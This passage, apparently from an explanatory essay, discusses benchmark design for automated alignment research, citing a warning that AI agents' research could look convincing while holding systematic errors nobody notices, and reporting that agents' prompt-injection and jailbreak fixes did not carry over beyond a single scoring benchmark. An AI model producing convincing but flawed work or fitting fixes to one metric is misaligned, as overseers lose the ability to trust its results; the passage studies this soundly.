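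Part of the alarm question could become a task like Anthropic's. Someone could collect tables in which the data really changed, record whether the model's accuracy fell, and score an agent's proposed alarms on tables the agent can't see. The agent could then try hundreds of designs. But whoever built that test would first have to decide how large a drop in accuracy matters and which changes are realistic, and those decisions are a substantial part of the research.

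Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, because many of its tasks are hard to supervise. Partly because of this argument, Anthropic's team limited its study to failures that already have benchmarks. In the blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the team writes that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper's more cautious reference to benchmarks specified in advance is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks, and the agents' fixes for prompt injection and jailbreaks didn't carry over when the score used only one benchmark.
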